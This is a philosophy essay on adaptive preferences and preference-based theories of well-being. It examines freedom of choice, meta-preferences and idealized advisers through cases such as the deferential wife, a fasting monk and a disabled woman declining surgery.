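A preference theorist can also value an option that someone is certain never to want. Baber (2010), in *Worlds, Capabilities and Well-Being*, counts the satisfaction of preferences that people "could easily have had" as well as those they actually have. She calls a state of affairs "fruitful" if it is compatible with satisfying many other preferences of either kind. On her account, people with "deformed" preferences are satisfied with fruitless states, which leave them unable to satisfy much else they might easily have wanted.

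This lets the preference theorist explain why having a full plate available is better for Meena even though she never finishes it. If only a small portion is available, it satisfies Meena as she is, but it would leave her hungry if she had grown up next door and learned to eat as much as her brothers. A full plate satisfies her either way, because she can leave what she doesn't want. This conclusion is close to Sen's, and Baber reaches it without a list of things that are good for everyone.

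The problem is that Meena now benefits from the satisfaction of a preference she doesn't have. Imagine a man who hates the sea but would have loved sailing if his parents had moved to the coast. If a marina opens near his home, it is hard to see how it benefits him. He differs from the person in Sobel's example who has never tried pineapple but would enjoy it, because he would hate sailing if he tried it. Preference theories were attractive partly because they tie a person's good to what that person would find compelling, and what this man would have wanted in a different life seems a poor substitute.

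Much also depends on which preferences count as nearby. If Jayamma would take the moulding job as soon as someone offered it, her preference for it is clearly nearby. If another woman would want the job only after years of schooling in another town, her preference is further away, and on Baber's theory she may lose little by being shut out. Yet she may be the one whose circumstances have limited her most. A theorist could count preferences for health, schooling and decent work as always nearby, however long someone would take to form them, but would then be choosing the preferences to fit a list.

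Preferences that vary with circumstances can also fail to rank lives. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Their preferences therefore provide no stable standard for comparing the two lives. Adding the preferences they would have had in the other life doesn't help, because each life then has one preference for it and one against. Being free to marry and to divorce is still fruitful in Baber's sense, since it leaves room for both preferences. Her theory seems better suited to valuing menus than to ranking two such lives.

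### Wanting to have the choice

Jill may prefer being an engineer who could have taught to being one who had no alternative. If so, closing the teaching colleges frustrates a preference she already has. A preference theorist can then say that she is worse off, and doesn't need to mention her future tastes or any other life she might have led.

To allow for this, the theorist has to describe Jill's outcome more fully, as "choosing engineering when she could have taught" rather than just "engineering". Sen's "refined" functionings are descriptions of this kind. Crocker, in *Functioning and Capability*, lists choosing to eat as a functioning separate from eating, enjoying the food, digesting it and being well nourished. The man who fasts can therefore prefer a day when there is food in the house to a day when there is none.

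Including the alternatives in the description of a choice is probably the best reply available for people who care about having options, but it makes inconsistent choices harder to spot. Someone who picks an apple over an orange, and then picks the orange over the apple when there is also a pear on the table, seems to have contradicted themselves. If we describe the first choice as "an apple from a bowl of two" and the second as "an orange from a bowl of three", the contradiction disappears, and almost any other could be removed the same way. A theorist who relies on consistency to find mistakes should therefore use the longer description only when the person cares about the difference.

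We also can't tell from the longer description how much a choice is worth. Jill might be glad to have teaching as an alternative to engineering but get nothing from the chance to become a pickpocket.

### Three excellent options and three awful ones

In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu tried to measure the freedom a menu gives without using preferences at all. Foster explains the three conditions they placed on any such measure:

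- *Anonymity*: any two menus with only one option give equal freedom.
- *Strict monotonicity*: a menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option they share, makes no difference to which of them gives more freedom.

Each condition sounds reasonable. The first, for example, fits the idea that someone with a single option has no choice at all, however good the option is. But the only ranking that meets all three conditions orders menus by their number of options.

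Sen objects that this gives absurd results. In one example, he compares a menu of three options that are great, terrific and wonderful with a menu of three that are bad, awful and dismal. By anonymity, "great" alone gives as much freedom as "bad" alone, so by independence, adding "terrific" to both makes {great, terrific} tie with {bad, terrific}. "Terrific" alone also ties with "awful" alone, so adding "bad" to both makes {bad, terrific} tie with {bad, awful}. Therefore {great, terrific} ties with {bad, awful}. Similar steps with "wonderful" and "dismal" show that the two menus of three tie as well. Adding another horrible option to the second menu then gives it more freedom than the first.

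Foster traces the trouble mainly to anonymity. He shows that if we keep it and weaken the other two conditions, we can still only count options, count them up to some maximum, or treat all menus alike. Counting makes sense when we know nothing about the options except that they differ, but we usually know more.

Sen proposed a way of using this knowledge. One menu gives at least as much freedom as another if we can pair each option on the second with a different option on the first that is at least as good. The three excellent options pass this test against the three awful ones. A single excellent option does not, because two of the awful ones have no partner, so Sen's method leaves those menus unranked. (Under indirect utility the single excellent option wins easily.)

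The phrase "at least as good" requires a ranking of the options, which must come from either the person's preferences or a view about what people have reason to value. Sugden's criterion needs no such ranking, but it can't compare these menus. So even someone who thinks options matter for their own sake usually needs to know how good the options are.

### Bob and the medical schools

If the ranking comes from a person's preferences, adaptation can distort the value of menus too. In *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, Costella (2023) gives the example of Bob, who can become a doctor or a farmer and prefers to be a doctor. A new government then bans every university that teaches medicine, and Bob adapts and comes to prefer farming.

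Suppose we measure his freedom by counting the options he ranks highest. By his original preferences, the ban reduced his freedom, because it removed his favourite option, being a doctor. By his new preferences, farming is his favourite, and he could farm both before and after the ban. He now seems to have lost no freedom, only because he no longer wants the option the government took away.

Some economists would replace Bob's preferences with reasonable ones. Costella objects that people disagree about what is reasonable. A theorist could try to work out which preferences are reasonable from Bob's own deeper values, but would then have to know how the jobs rank on each value, and Bob may not know this himself.

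Costella keeps Bob's actual preferences but uses them to answer a different question, whether an option gives him a way to express himself. The idea comes from Scanlon. Someone who turns down medicine to farm shows something about what matters to him, which he could not show if farming were the only job open to him. On her account, an option that a person doesn't choose adds to self-expression if the person can compare it with their favourite option, is not indifferent between the two, and has at least one concern that does not rank it below the favourite.

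This last condition excludes options like being beaten to death. None of Bob's concerns favours it, so he expresses nothing by rejecting it that he doesn't already express by living a good life.

Medicine meets all three conditions even after Bob has adapted. He now ranks farming higher overall, but some of his concerns, such as a wish to look after sick people, still favour medicine. Costella argues that this is true on most philosophical accounts of adaptive preferences, including Elster's, because on those accounts adaptation doesn't change how each concern ranks the options. Before the ban Bob had two options that mattered to his self-expression, and afterwards he has one, so he has lost some freedom whether we use his preferences from before or after he adapted.

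Her proposal works well if Jayamma would refuse the moulding job. Jayamma knows the job is safer and better paid, so presumably at least two of her concerns favour it, even if she prefers carrying bricks overall. We can then say, without correcting her preference, that being able to turn the job down would let her express herself in a way she can't while only men can have it.

But to turn this into a claim about well-being, a preference theorist has to add that self-expression is good for Jayamma, and on a preference theory that depends on whether she would want it. Costella also acknowledges a limit to her method. A woman in a conservative society may judge a miniskirt worse than a long dress in every respect, because her society has shaped the concerns she judges by. Being able to wear one may make her freer, but on Costella's account it adds nothing to her self-expression. Meena may be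 in a similar position if she has learned to treat even her own hunger as no reason to eat more.

### What people think about hospital menus

Preference theorists also need to know how many people care about having options. In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) studied this with 4,902 people in ten countries: Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr Green and Mr Yellow, two identical men who need a low-risk operation and four days in hospital to recover. The men's insurance plans offer different hospitals, each with separate percentage ratings for staff and comfort.

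Participants compared 15 pairs of plans. For each pair they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which plan was better, all things considered. The researchers counted someone as valuing freedom for itself if they judged one plan freer and better overall, even though its best hospital was no better than the other plan's best. Indirect utility rules out this pattern of answers.

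Participants had about seven opportunities on average to answer in this way, and did so 48 per cent of the time. About 85 per cent did so at least once. Among those who could prefer a freer plan whose best hospital was worse, about a third did so at least once. The results were similar in all ten countries.

A wish for flexibility can't explain all of this. In some comparisons, the longer plan only added a hospital that rated worse for both staff and comfort than one already included, so nobody would choose it even if their priorities between the two changed. In the comparisons where flexibility could not be the reason, people still valued freedom for itself 40 per cent of the time.

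In the comparison with the worst hospital, both plans offered the same two good hospitals, and one added a third rated just 20 per cent for staff and 30 per cent for comfort. About 25 per cent of participants preferred the longer plan, 28 per cent preferred the shorter one, and the rest saw no difference. The researchers' measure also counts people who thought the shorter plan was both freer and better. At least 450 of the roughly 1,660 answers that met the test in this comparison must have been of this kind, because only about 1,200 people preferred the longer plan. These answers hardly show a preference for extra options, though they still contradict indirect utility.

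People also seem to judge freedom and welfare differently. When one plan offered three mediocre hospitals and the other a single excellent one, 69 per cent said the first gave more freedom, but 73 per cent said the second was the better plan. Overall, 68 per cent ranked the plans' freedom mainly by counting options, much as Pattanaik and Xu do, but only 16 per cent ranked their overall value that way. Most people can apparently think that three poor options give more freedom than one excellent option and still agree with Sen about which menu they would rather have.

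The participants judged plans for two strangers, Mr Green and Mr Yellow. Ferreira and colleagues could not rule out that some participants were guessing what the two men would like, so they interpret the answers mainly as views about policy. The question about which plan was better also always came after the one about freedom, which may have encouraged participants to give freedom more weight.

An earlier laboratory experiment by Fabrice Le Lec and Benoît Tarroux (2020) points the other way. In choices about their own consumption, participants valued a menu *less* than their favourite option on it. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that participants feared making a mistake when they had more options. But the participants restricted their own options, whereas Mr Green had to take whatever his insurer offered. Picking a shorter menu is itself a choice, so the experiment doesn't show that people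 would be happy for someone else to shorten their menus.

Having options may be a burden. Real people have reason to fear a long menu because they sometimes pick the wrong dish by mistake, which a person with ideal preferences would never do. A theorist who asks only what the ideal person would choose could therefore overestimate how much real people gain from extra options.

### The locked kitchen

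Both experiments concern what people want, so neither shows whether options benefit someone who doesn't want them. Suppose several monks are fasting for a day when the abbot locks the kitchen. The first isn't sure he can last until evening. On Kreps's and Arrow's account, he loses something because he may come to want food. The second is certain he won't eat, but he could easily have been less devout, and on Baber's account this is enough for the lock to make him worse off. The third regards his fast as a sacrifice, which means little to him unless he could have eaten, so the lock frustrates a preference he already has.

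The fourth, Tomas, wants an empty stomach only because it helps him pray. He knows he won't want food, would want it only if he had lived a very different life, and doesn't care whether the kitchen is open. Costella could say that if Tomas gets hungry, turning down food lets him express himself, but Tomas doesn't care about that either. A preference theorist has to conclude that the lock makes him no worse off. Sen could reply, correctly, that Tomas is less free than he was, but it is hard to see how his day has gone any worse. If the abbot has wronged him by deciding for him, that is a separate complaint.

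Tomas is an easy case because he knows what having alternatives is like and has decided he can do without them. Suppose Jayamma said that she would never mould bricks, could not imagine wanting to, and saw no point in anyone asking her. She might care as little about having the choice as Tomas does, but she has had hardly any choices from which to learn whether they matter to her. A preference theorist who looks only at how much each of them cares has to treat them alike. To treat them differently, the theorist would have to ask how Jayamma became indifferent, or whether she would want to remain so.

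## Do preferences about preferences close the gap?

Whether Jayamma would want to remain indifferent depends on her preferences about her own preferences. A woman who accepts her lot but wishes she didn't differs from one who is glad to accept it, even if both want the same things from the kiln. A preference theorist can try to answer the critics by counting these higher-level preferences too.

### Wanting to want

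The philosopher Harry Frankfurt built an account of free will on this idea in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt was most interested in second-order volitions, in which someone wants a desire to be the one that moves them to act. For example, a doctor has a second-order desire but no second-order volition if he wants to crave heroin to learn what the craving feels like, but doesn't want it to make him take any.

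Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug, hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. As Rostbøll points out, this man does desire the drug, or he wouldn't be an addict, but he doesn't want to want it. The willing addict is happy with his craving and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever was necessary to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt also describes a "wanton" addict, who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

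Sen reached a similar idea from economics. In "Rational Fools" (1977) he complained that economists give each person a single ranking and expect it to represent the person's interests, welfare, moral judgment and behaviour. He wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). Harsanyi had already given people two rankings, one ethical and one subjective, but Sen objected that this leaves open what a person should do when the two conflict (*Amartya Sen's commitments*, 2012).

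His solution was to rank the rankings. If X is a set of options and Y is the set of all possible rankings of X, a *meta-ranking* is a ranking of Y. Suppose Priya prefers eating meat every day to eating it only on Sundays, and prefers eating it only on Sundays to never eating it. She would most like to have a vegetarian's preferences, with "never" at the top, but she would also be glad to have preferences with "only on Sundays" at the top. Her meta-ranking includes this second-best ranking as well as the ideal one, so she makes progress by her own standards if she comes to prefer eating meat only on Sundays.

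Frankfurt wanted to explain free will and Sen wanted to make room for moral judgment, so neither was proposing a theory of welfare. But a preference theorist can borrow from both. Few people want fear, habit or low expectations to decide what they want. If these have narrowed a woman's wants and she would prefer that they hadn't, her preferences are not fully satisfied, even if she is content with what she has. To satisfy them, others would have to give her what she needs to want differently, such as schooling, safety and a chance to try other kinds of work. These are largely the capabilities that Nussbaum cares about, but the reason for providing them would be the woman's own preferences.

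### The addict, the laundry worker and the wife

The proposal works for the unwilling addict, who corrects his own preference for the drug, as Harsanyi's addict did. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the desire that does or would move them to act. Locking the addict in a room without drugs would therefore not give him the will he wants, because his craving would still move him to take them if someone opened the door. He gets that will only when he can turn the drug down, so the proposal also protects something very like a capability.

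Rosa left school at fourteen to work in a laundry. At forty she wants little more than a quiet week and enough money for the rent, and this bothers her. She suspects that she would care about books or politics if she hadn't learnt so early to expect nothing. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes similar cases. Someone may be reluctant to move away from their family, or averse to divorce, only because of their upbringing, and see no good reason for feeling that way when they think it over.

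Rosa's wish to want more gives other people a reason to offer her evening classes, even if she doesn't yet want to attend one. They can't tell from this wish which classes to offer, though they could let her try several. A pill that made her ambitious would satisfy the wish, but if nothing else in her life changed, she would only be frustrated. Presumably she wants bigger ambitions together with some chance of achieving them, and a careful theorist can describe her meta-preference that way.

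A bigger problem is that meta-preferences can also adapt over time. If nobody offers Rosa anything, she may have stopped minding by fifty. Her wants would then match her wishes about them, and a theorist who counted only her preferences at the time would have to say that her life had improved.

The philosopher Thomas Hill imagined a wife who never minded deferring to her husband. In a passage that *How would you respond to the deferential wife scenario?* quotes, she buys the clothes he prefers, invites the guests he wants and willingly moves to another city for his career. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his.

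Suppose she feels a pang at leaving her friends behind. She would want it not to influence her, just as the unwilling addict wants his craving not to influence him. A theorist who gives priority to higher-order desires has to treat her wish to stay near her friends as an intrusion. Giving them priority makes the preference theory worse in her case, because a theorist who counted all her desires would give that wish at least some weight.

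Some religious writers encourage wives to have higher-order desires of this kind. *The Ideology of Wifely Submission* quotes Martha Peace's 2005 advice book *The Excellent Wife*, which tells a wife that she may be wiser than her husband but should still defer to him, as a soldier salutes a superior officer. A wife can follow this advice while thinking her husband is wrong, as long as she wants her own opinion not to decide the matter.

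Looking at how other wives behave wouldn't reveal the problem either. Silva-Leander (2011), in *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, tries to infer meta-preferences from choices. He defines them more narrowly than Frankfurt does, as rankings that the members of a group share once they look beyond their own interests. He assumes that anyone who chooses x over y prefers x out of self-interest, because of the shared ranking, or both, and that one person's self-interested motive is statistically independent of another's. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that any one wife defers out of self-interest. If ten wives in a village all defer, the chance that all ten do so out of self-interest is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, so the chance that they share a reasoned preference for deferring is at least 0.97.

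The calculation fails if all ten fear a beating, because their self-interested motives then have a common cause. If they all grew up with the same sermons, they may really share the preference, but their agreement is no reason to trust it.

### Does a higher desire have more authority?

Watson asks why anyone should care more about a desire just because it is about other desires. A person could be indifferent to which of his second-order desires wins, just as the wanton addict is indifferent to which of his first-order desires wins. Adding a third-order desire wouldn't help, because the same question arises at every level. Watson says that bringing higher-order desires into a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". Sobel notes a similar argument by the philosopher Michael Smith, who thinks that followers of Hume have no good reason to favour a second-order desire over whichever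 desire is stronger.

The second-order desire may even be the one that a person's upbringing or circumstances produced. Watson imagines a man who thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and wants nothing to do with them. If he thinks this only because of how his parents raised him, his second-order desire is the adapted one, and his first-order desires may be a better guide to what would be good for him.

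Watson gives a person's values the authority that Frankfurt gives to higher-order desires. People's values are the aims and principles they would defend when they are calm and not deceiving themselves. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face, but he sees nothing good in it. Watson adds that people usually ask themselves which action is worth taking, not which of their desires should win. On this view, the addict wants his craving to lose because he thinks abstaining is worthwhile.

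This seems to better explain why we should listen to the addict, and to Rosa if she thinks learning is worthwhile. It doesn't help with the deferential wife, who can explain calmly and sincerely why it is good to serve her husband.

Frankfurt first answered the worry about ever higher levels of desire by saying that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further question remains. Watson called this arbitrary, and Frankfurt later conceded that the account was "terribly obscure", according to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. Frankfurt then compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added the figures twice can reasonably stop because he is confident that he would get the same answer again. Similarly, people identify wholeheartedly with a desire when they endorse it without reservation and expect that further thought wouldn't change their minds.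 Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress, but argues that they still don't explain what makes someone a person.

Wholeheartedness is a poor test for adaptation. The unwilling addict and Rosa are both in conflict with themselves, while the deferential wife is not. She still endorses her preferences when she reflects on them, but she would also do so if the standards she reflected with were mistaken. If a friend persuaded her to take her own interests a little more seriously, she would become less wholehearted, and it would be odd to conclude that her preferences had become less trustworthy. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, observes that over twenty-five years Frankfurt became less concerned with moral responsibility and more with an ideal of psychic health, but people can be at peace with themselves and still be badly off.

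Scanlon also gives an example that supports taking the deferential wife's pang seriously. A husband has no doubt that his wife's feelings matter, but he has to remind himself to consider them. Scanlon thinks the husband's spontaneous reactions belong to him as much as his considered judgments do, and that his wife could reasonably wish he didn't need the reminder. The deferential wife, in contrast, has spontaneous feelings that she reminds herself to ignore. If spontaneous reactions are a person's own, then her sadness about her friends is hers, and a theorist shouldn't discard it just because she would like to be rid of it.

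Another way to defend higher-order desires is to count only those that people acquired in the right way. A weak version requires that a person not object to how she acquired the desire. The deferential wife would probably pass, since she may know that her mother and her church taught her to defer, and be grateful to them. A stronger version requires that she could have formed a different desire. Like any test based on a desire's history, this depends partly on her capabilities.

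Suppose two women believe that wives should submit. Ruth came to believe it at thirty, after a career and a first marriage between equals. Anna grew up with the belief and has never met anyone who doubted it. Anna is as sincere as Ruth, but Ruth's endorsement is better evidence that this life suits her. Tomas differs from Jayamma in the same way, because he has found that he can do without choices and she has hardly had any.

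Anna might have reached the same conclusion after a life like Ruth's, so her history is a reason to doubt her preference but not to reverse it. *The Ideology of Wifely Submission* recommends respecting such women as agents while engaging them in "reflective conversation about desire and its ramifications". A conversation can't give Anna Ruth's ten years of experience, but it could show her that other women have thought about the question and answered it differently.

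### Being able to change one's mind

Arrow would treat the possibility that Anna will change her mind as uncertainty. In his formula, options are worth keeping because nobody knows which tastes or values a person will turn out to have. Sen accepts this as one reason to value options, but he thinks the freedom to revise one's values at will is something further. A person can decide to reconsider what she cares about instead of just waiting to find out what she will want.

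Suppose Lena and Ines both have a 0.3 chance of coming to prefer teaching to engineering, each job would be worth the same to both of them, and both jobs will stay open. Lena will think about it and make up her own mind. Ines's father controls what she reads and whom she meets, and he will decide which career to make her want. Arrow's formula uses only the menu, the probabilities and the value of each option, so it gives the same result for both women, even though Lena has a freedom that Ines lacks.

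In *Freedom and Social Choice*, Arrow (2006) was not persuaded to give up his mild support for treating freedom as flexibility. He ended with examples from history and literature that complicate the high value people tend to place on freedom.

If Ines would rather make up her own mind, a preference theorist can agree with Sen about her, because her father is frustrating one of her meta-preferences. But he may have raised her to be glad of his guidance. In that case, if the ability to revise one's preferences is good only for people who want it, Ines loses nothing by lacking it, and neither does the deferential wife.

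Frankfurt himself distinguished having the will one wants from being free to have it. The willing addict has the will he wants. According to Scanlon's account of the example, he takes the drug freely but lacks free will, because the desire he acts on only happens to be one he approves of. If he stopped approving, he would keep taking the drug. He doesn't care about this, so a theorist who counts only his preferences and meta-preferences can't say he is missing anything.

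The ability to revise preferences can also matter because we need people to have it before we can trust what they say they want. When only one candidate is allowed to stand in an election, the result doesn't show that the voters support him, though many may. Similarly, if Ines could not have come to disagree with her father, her agreement tells us little about what is good for her. The ability matters here whether or not she wants it, because other people need her to have it to learn much from her agreement.

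A plausible condition is that people could notice a reason to change their minds if there were one, and that noticing it would make some difference to them. The condition can't require that people be able to drop any preference whenever they like, since a mother may be unable to stop loving her child, and nobody doubts her wishes for the child on that account. Watson points out that we can step back from some of our values only by relying on other values. Ines therefore also needs to have met other ideas about how to live, and her father has kept her from them.

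A preference theorist can accept all this and still say the ability is only a source of evidence, not a part of anyone's good. But the evidence goes out of date. Suppose by fifty Ruth has no money of her own, no friends outside her church and a husband who opens her letters. She says she still believes what she came to believe at thirty, and she may be right. But if she had begun to doubt it, she would have had no safe way to explore her doubts, and she might have learnt to put them out of her mind. A theorist who wants to keep relying on Ruth's preferences therefore has a reason to protect her ability to revise them for the rest of her life, even if she never uses it.

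## Deprivation that survives reflection

Suppose Anna forms her preferences under every condition a preference theorist could ask for. She reads what she likes and spends a year working in a city, where she stays with couples who share the decisions and the housework. She has her own money, and nobody will hurt her if she doesn't go home. Her preferences are consistent, and she has thought hard about them. She then goes home to a husband who decides how she spends her days, and she says she prefers to live this way.

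If Anna is still worse off than she would have been in the city, her informed preferences don't fully capture how well off she is. But it matters why she went home. Leaving may have meant giving up too much, she may have judged both lives by standards she learned when she knew only one of them, or life at home may really suit her.

### When leaving costs too much

Suppose Anna's life at home is worth 6 to her. Life in the city would be worth 9, but moving there for good would end her ties to her mother and sisters, a loss of 4. Leaving is therefore worth 5, so she stays. This is the right choice given her options, though she would much rather live in the city and keep those ties.

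A preference theorist can say all of this. People also have preferences about options that nobody offers them, as Baber argued about Jayamma, so Anna's own ranking shows that she is worse off than she could be. It also shows that cutting the loss below 3 would help, because she would then prefer leaving to staying. If her church let families visit former members, and this cut the loss to 2, leaving would be worth 7 and she would go, without any change in her values.

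The philosopher Serene Khader makes a similar point about the widows near Calcutta who rarely reported poor health. As *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) explains, a widow whose circumstances are unlikely to improve may have good reason to go hungry so that her children can eat. She may care more about them than about herself, or expect them to look after her later. She has not misjudged her interests, and presumably she would rather everyone ate.

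The numbers don't show who is responsible for the loss. Anna might lose 4 because her family would shun her, or because the city is far away and she would miss them. She ranks her options the same way in both cases, but only in the first could her family stop doing what keeps her at home. Some losses also can't be separated from leaving. If she loves her mother's company for the faith they share, no visiting rule will preserve that once she has given up the faith. It is then hard to say that anyone has deprived her of a life in the city with nothing lost, because nobody could live that life.

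### Judging by the values one grew up with

Suppose Anna would value life in the city at 5 instead of 9, even if she could keep her family. She now knows what marriages between equals are like, and she doesn't admire them. To her, a wife who argues with her husband is failing at what matters most. As Watson pointed out, people can question some of their values only by relying on other values, and Anna learned all of hers in the same house. She is like the deferential wife, whose calm judgment also favours deference.

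A longer stay might have changed Anna's mind. After ten years in the city, she might value life there at 9 and pity the women at home. Bykvist worried about people who would prefer whichever life they didn't choose. Anna might instead come to prefer whichever life she is living. That would be more comfortable for her, but a theorist still couldn't use her preferences to determine which life is better.

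A theorist who wants a different answer from Anna has to correct more than her information. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* (Noggle 1999) shows how each reasonable correction leads to another. If I want a wrench only because I wrongly think it will do the job, getting it does me no good, so the theorist discards desires based on false beliefs. Cathy would love a cat but wrongly thinks she is allergic, so the theorist adds the desires she would have without that belief. Dave is lonely and has never thought of getting a cat, so the theorist also supplies missing information.

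Some people have been told that opera is wonderful but won't want to go until they have heard some, so the theorist adds experience to the requirements for an idealized preference. Other tastes take training. Someone may also be too shy to enjoy performing or too impatient to enjoy raising children, but might love either if their character changed.

By this point the theorist has no neutral way to decide what counts as a correction. We can correct a false belief by checking the facts, but we have no similar check for whether someone has the right personality. Noggle says that if he became more spiritual he might want a life of meditation, and if he became more worldly he might want an MBA. To avoid favouring either character, his ideal observer would have to consider every life from the point of view of every person Noggle could become. Anna's ideal observer would have to consider the points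 of view of the Anna who loves the city and of an Anna who joined a stricter church.

### Advisers who know too much

In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two objections that the philosopher Connie Rosati made to such advisers that year. One is that a person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants. Take someone who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand what this is like for the friends, her adviser has to feel for them. But if she lacks that sympathy herself, she may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them who loves chocolate wants it.

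Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. We can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming different people. But to appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness", an adviser would have to become the kind of person suited to each. Anyone who could change that completely would have no settled personality left with which to prefer one life to the other. Norlin thinks this shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one couldn't exist.

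In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) also argued that the full-information approach is unworkable, partly because what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. Before her year away, Anna had never met anyone who doubted that wives should submit, and this was part of what her life was like. An adviser who remembers the city can't experience that life as Anna did, but needs those memories to compare it with life in the city. Sobel later used a related difficulty to defend the reason for idealizing preferences. He pointed out that it is so hard to know what a highly idealized person would want that nobody trying to rig a theory would choose that method.

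Noggle reports that Don Loeb, like other critics, asks how anyone's good could consist in what an almost godlike being wants. Noggle quotes a philosopher who thinks that if he heard his ideal observer disagreed with him, he could reasonably reply, "So what?"

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a further problem with Railton's version, in which the adviser says what the actual person should want. The adviser can't want Anna to have a desire that would be irrational for her. Anna must be able to acquire the desire rationally, so the advice can't go beyond what the adviser could reliably communicate to her. If nothing Anna-Plus could tell Anna would give her a reason to want an equal marriage, then Anna-Plus can't reasonably want her to want one, however happy it would make her.

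The preference theorist therefore faces a dilemma. A demanding idealization might overturn Anna's preference, but the idealized Anna would be so different that the actual Anna would have little reason to listen to her. A modest idealization avoids this problem but leaves her preference unchanged.

Norlin points out that Rosati's objections apply only to theories that require people to know everything about their options. Rosati might accept a theory that required people to know only what they are able to know. She appeals to "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. A theory based on these conditions is close to the version Fumagalli defends and is the better choice for a preference theorist, but Anna already meets the conditions.

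Noggle hopes to avoid the dilemma by separating the concerns that make someone who they are from their more peripheral ones. This would help if Anna cared most about her daughters' futures and deferred to her husband only out of habit, because the habit could then give way to the deeper concern. But upbringing often determines which concerns are central, and obedience may be the first thing Anna would mention if asked who she was.

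### Is adapting bad in itself?

Accepting adapted preferences is a flaw in a theory only if adapting to one's circumstances is harmful. Elster thinks the problem is how the preference forms. His fox changes its mind about the grapes without noticing why. It would not be irrational for a fox to deliberately cultivate a taste for sweeter fruit on lower branches. By this standard Anna's preference may be sound, since she knows where it came from and has thought about whether to keep it.

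Nussbaum thinks Elster is wrong to focus on whether people adapt their preferences consciously. For her, an adaptation is bad because someone comes to want the wrong thing. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, cites her example of a child who gives up wanting to fly like a bird. It hardly matters whether the child did this consciously. Nussbaum also discusses videos that an Indian organization of self-employed women made to show women more of their options. We think it is progress when women who watch them want to earn their own money. We would not think so if the videos taught women never to leave home, or persuaded them that nature intended them to be beaten.

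A defender of informed preferences can answer part of this, because a video teaching a woman that nature intends her to be beaten would misinform her. But a video could portray staying at home accurately and still make it attractive, and Nussbaum would not call the resulting change in the woman's preferences progress.

Khader combines the two approaches. On her account, a preference is adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and probably wouldn't have formed in better ones. She therefore expects most people to lose such preferences when their conditions improve. Anna's preference didn't change after a year in the city, which is some evidence that it isn't adaptive, though a year is short compared with a childhood.

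By contrast, Donald Bruckner argues that many preferences that others dismiss as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, as long as the person endorses them on reflection. Dale Dorsey calls adaptive preferences a "red herring". In his view, adaptation is not what makes these preferences a problem for a theory of the good.

Some comparisons support Dorsey. Bob came to prefer farming only after his government closed the medical schools, while his neighbour always wanted to farm. If both now love the work, it is hard to see why farming should be worse for Bob. Or consider Meena, who learned in childhood to eat too little. Suppose a rich woman with no such history decides at forty to do the same, for no further purpose. If going hungry is bad for Meena, it seems just as bad for the rich woman.

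These comparisons suggest that adaptation gives critics no special objection to the preference theory, but they don't answer the older objection that people can want things that are bad for them. The theorist has to say that hunger is good for both women if they prefer it after thinking it over.

### Disabled people who like their lives

Elena has used a wheelchair since early childhood. A surgeon offers her a safe operation that would let her walk. She has friends who walk and knows what the operation could do for her, but she turns it down because she likes her body, her job and the basketball team she plays for. Her tastes formed while walking was out of reach, much as Anna's formed while she knew only one kind of marriage. If this is enough to discount Anna's preference, it seems enough to discount Elena's.

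Elizabeth Barnes argues in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* that the capability approach has to discount a preference for living with a disability. The approach treats a physical disability as the lack of one or more basic goods, such as bodily health, so a disabled life can't be as good as an otherwise similar life without the disability. Someone who prefers the disabled life therefore prefers something worse because something better was unavailable, and on Nussbaum's account such a preference doesn't count. Yet many disabled people flourish. Barnes's argument leaves capability theorists to either admit that the missing good isn't essential or ignore the people who know most about living without it.

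Some people who go without something on the list don't create this difficulty. A celibate monk, for example, can agree that the opportunity for sexual satisfaction is valuable and still give it up. But if an asexual person thinks a life without that opportunity lacks nothing, their view is evidence against including it.

A capability theorist can reply that the list should include getting from place to place, not walking. Elena can move around as well as anyone where there are ramps and lifts, so she lacks a capability only where there are none. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* similarly concludes that the approach would not ordinarily exclude disabled people's preferences. But the reply doesn't cover every impairment. A woman who was born deaf may be unable to hear music whatever changes are made to her surroundings, and she may say she misses nothing. If the list implies that her life is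 worse because she can't hear music, there seems to be more reason to trust her judgment of her own life than the list.

We need a reason to trust Elena more than Anna that doesn't just repeat what we already think of wheelchairs and obedient wives. Asking people who have lived both ways doesn't help much, because we can do that for both women. We can check Elena's judgment against that of people who became disabled as adults, and Anna's against that of Ruth, who had a career and an equal marriage before she came to believe in submission. A better reason is that Anna's husband gains from her obedience. He and her church had a motive to teach her to want it whether or not it was good for her, while nobody gains much from Elena's liking her wheelchair. A preference theorist can distrust Anna's preference on these grounds without a list of goods, though a husband can benefit from something that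 is also good for his wife.

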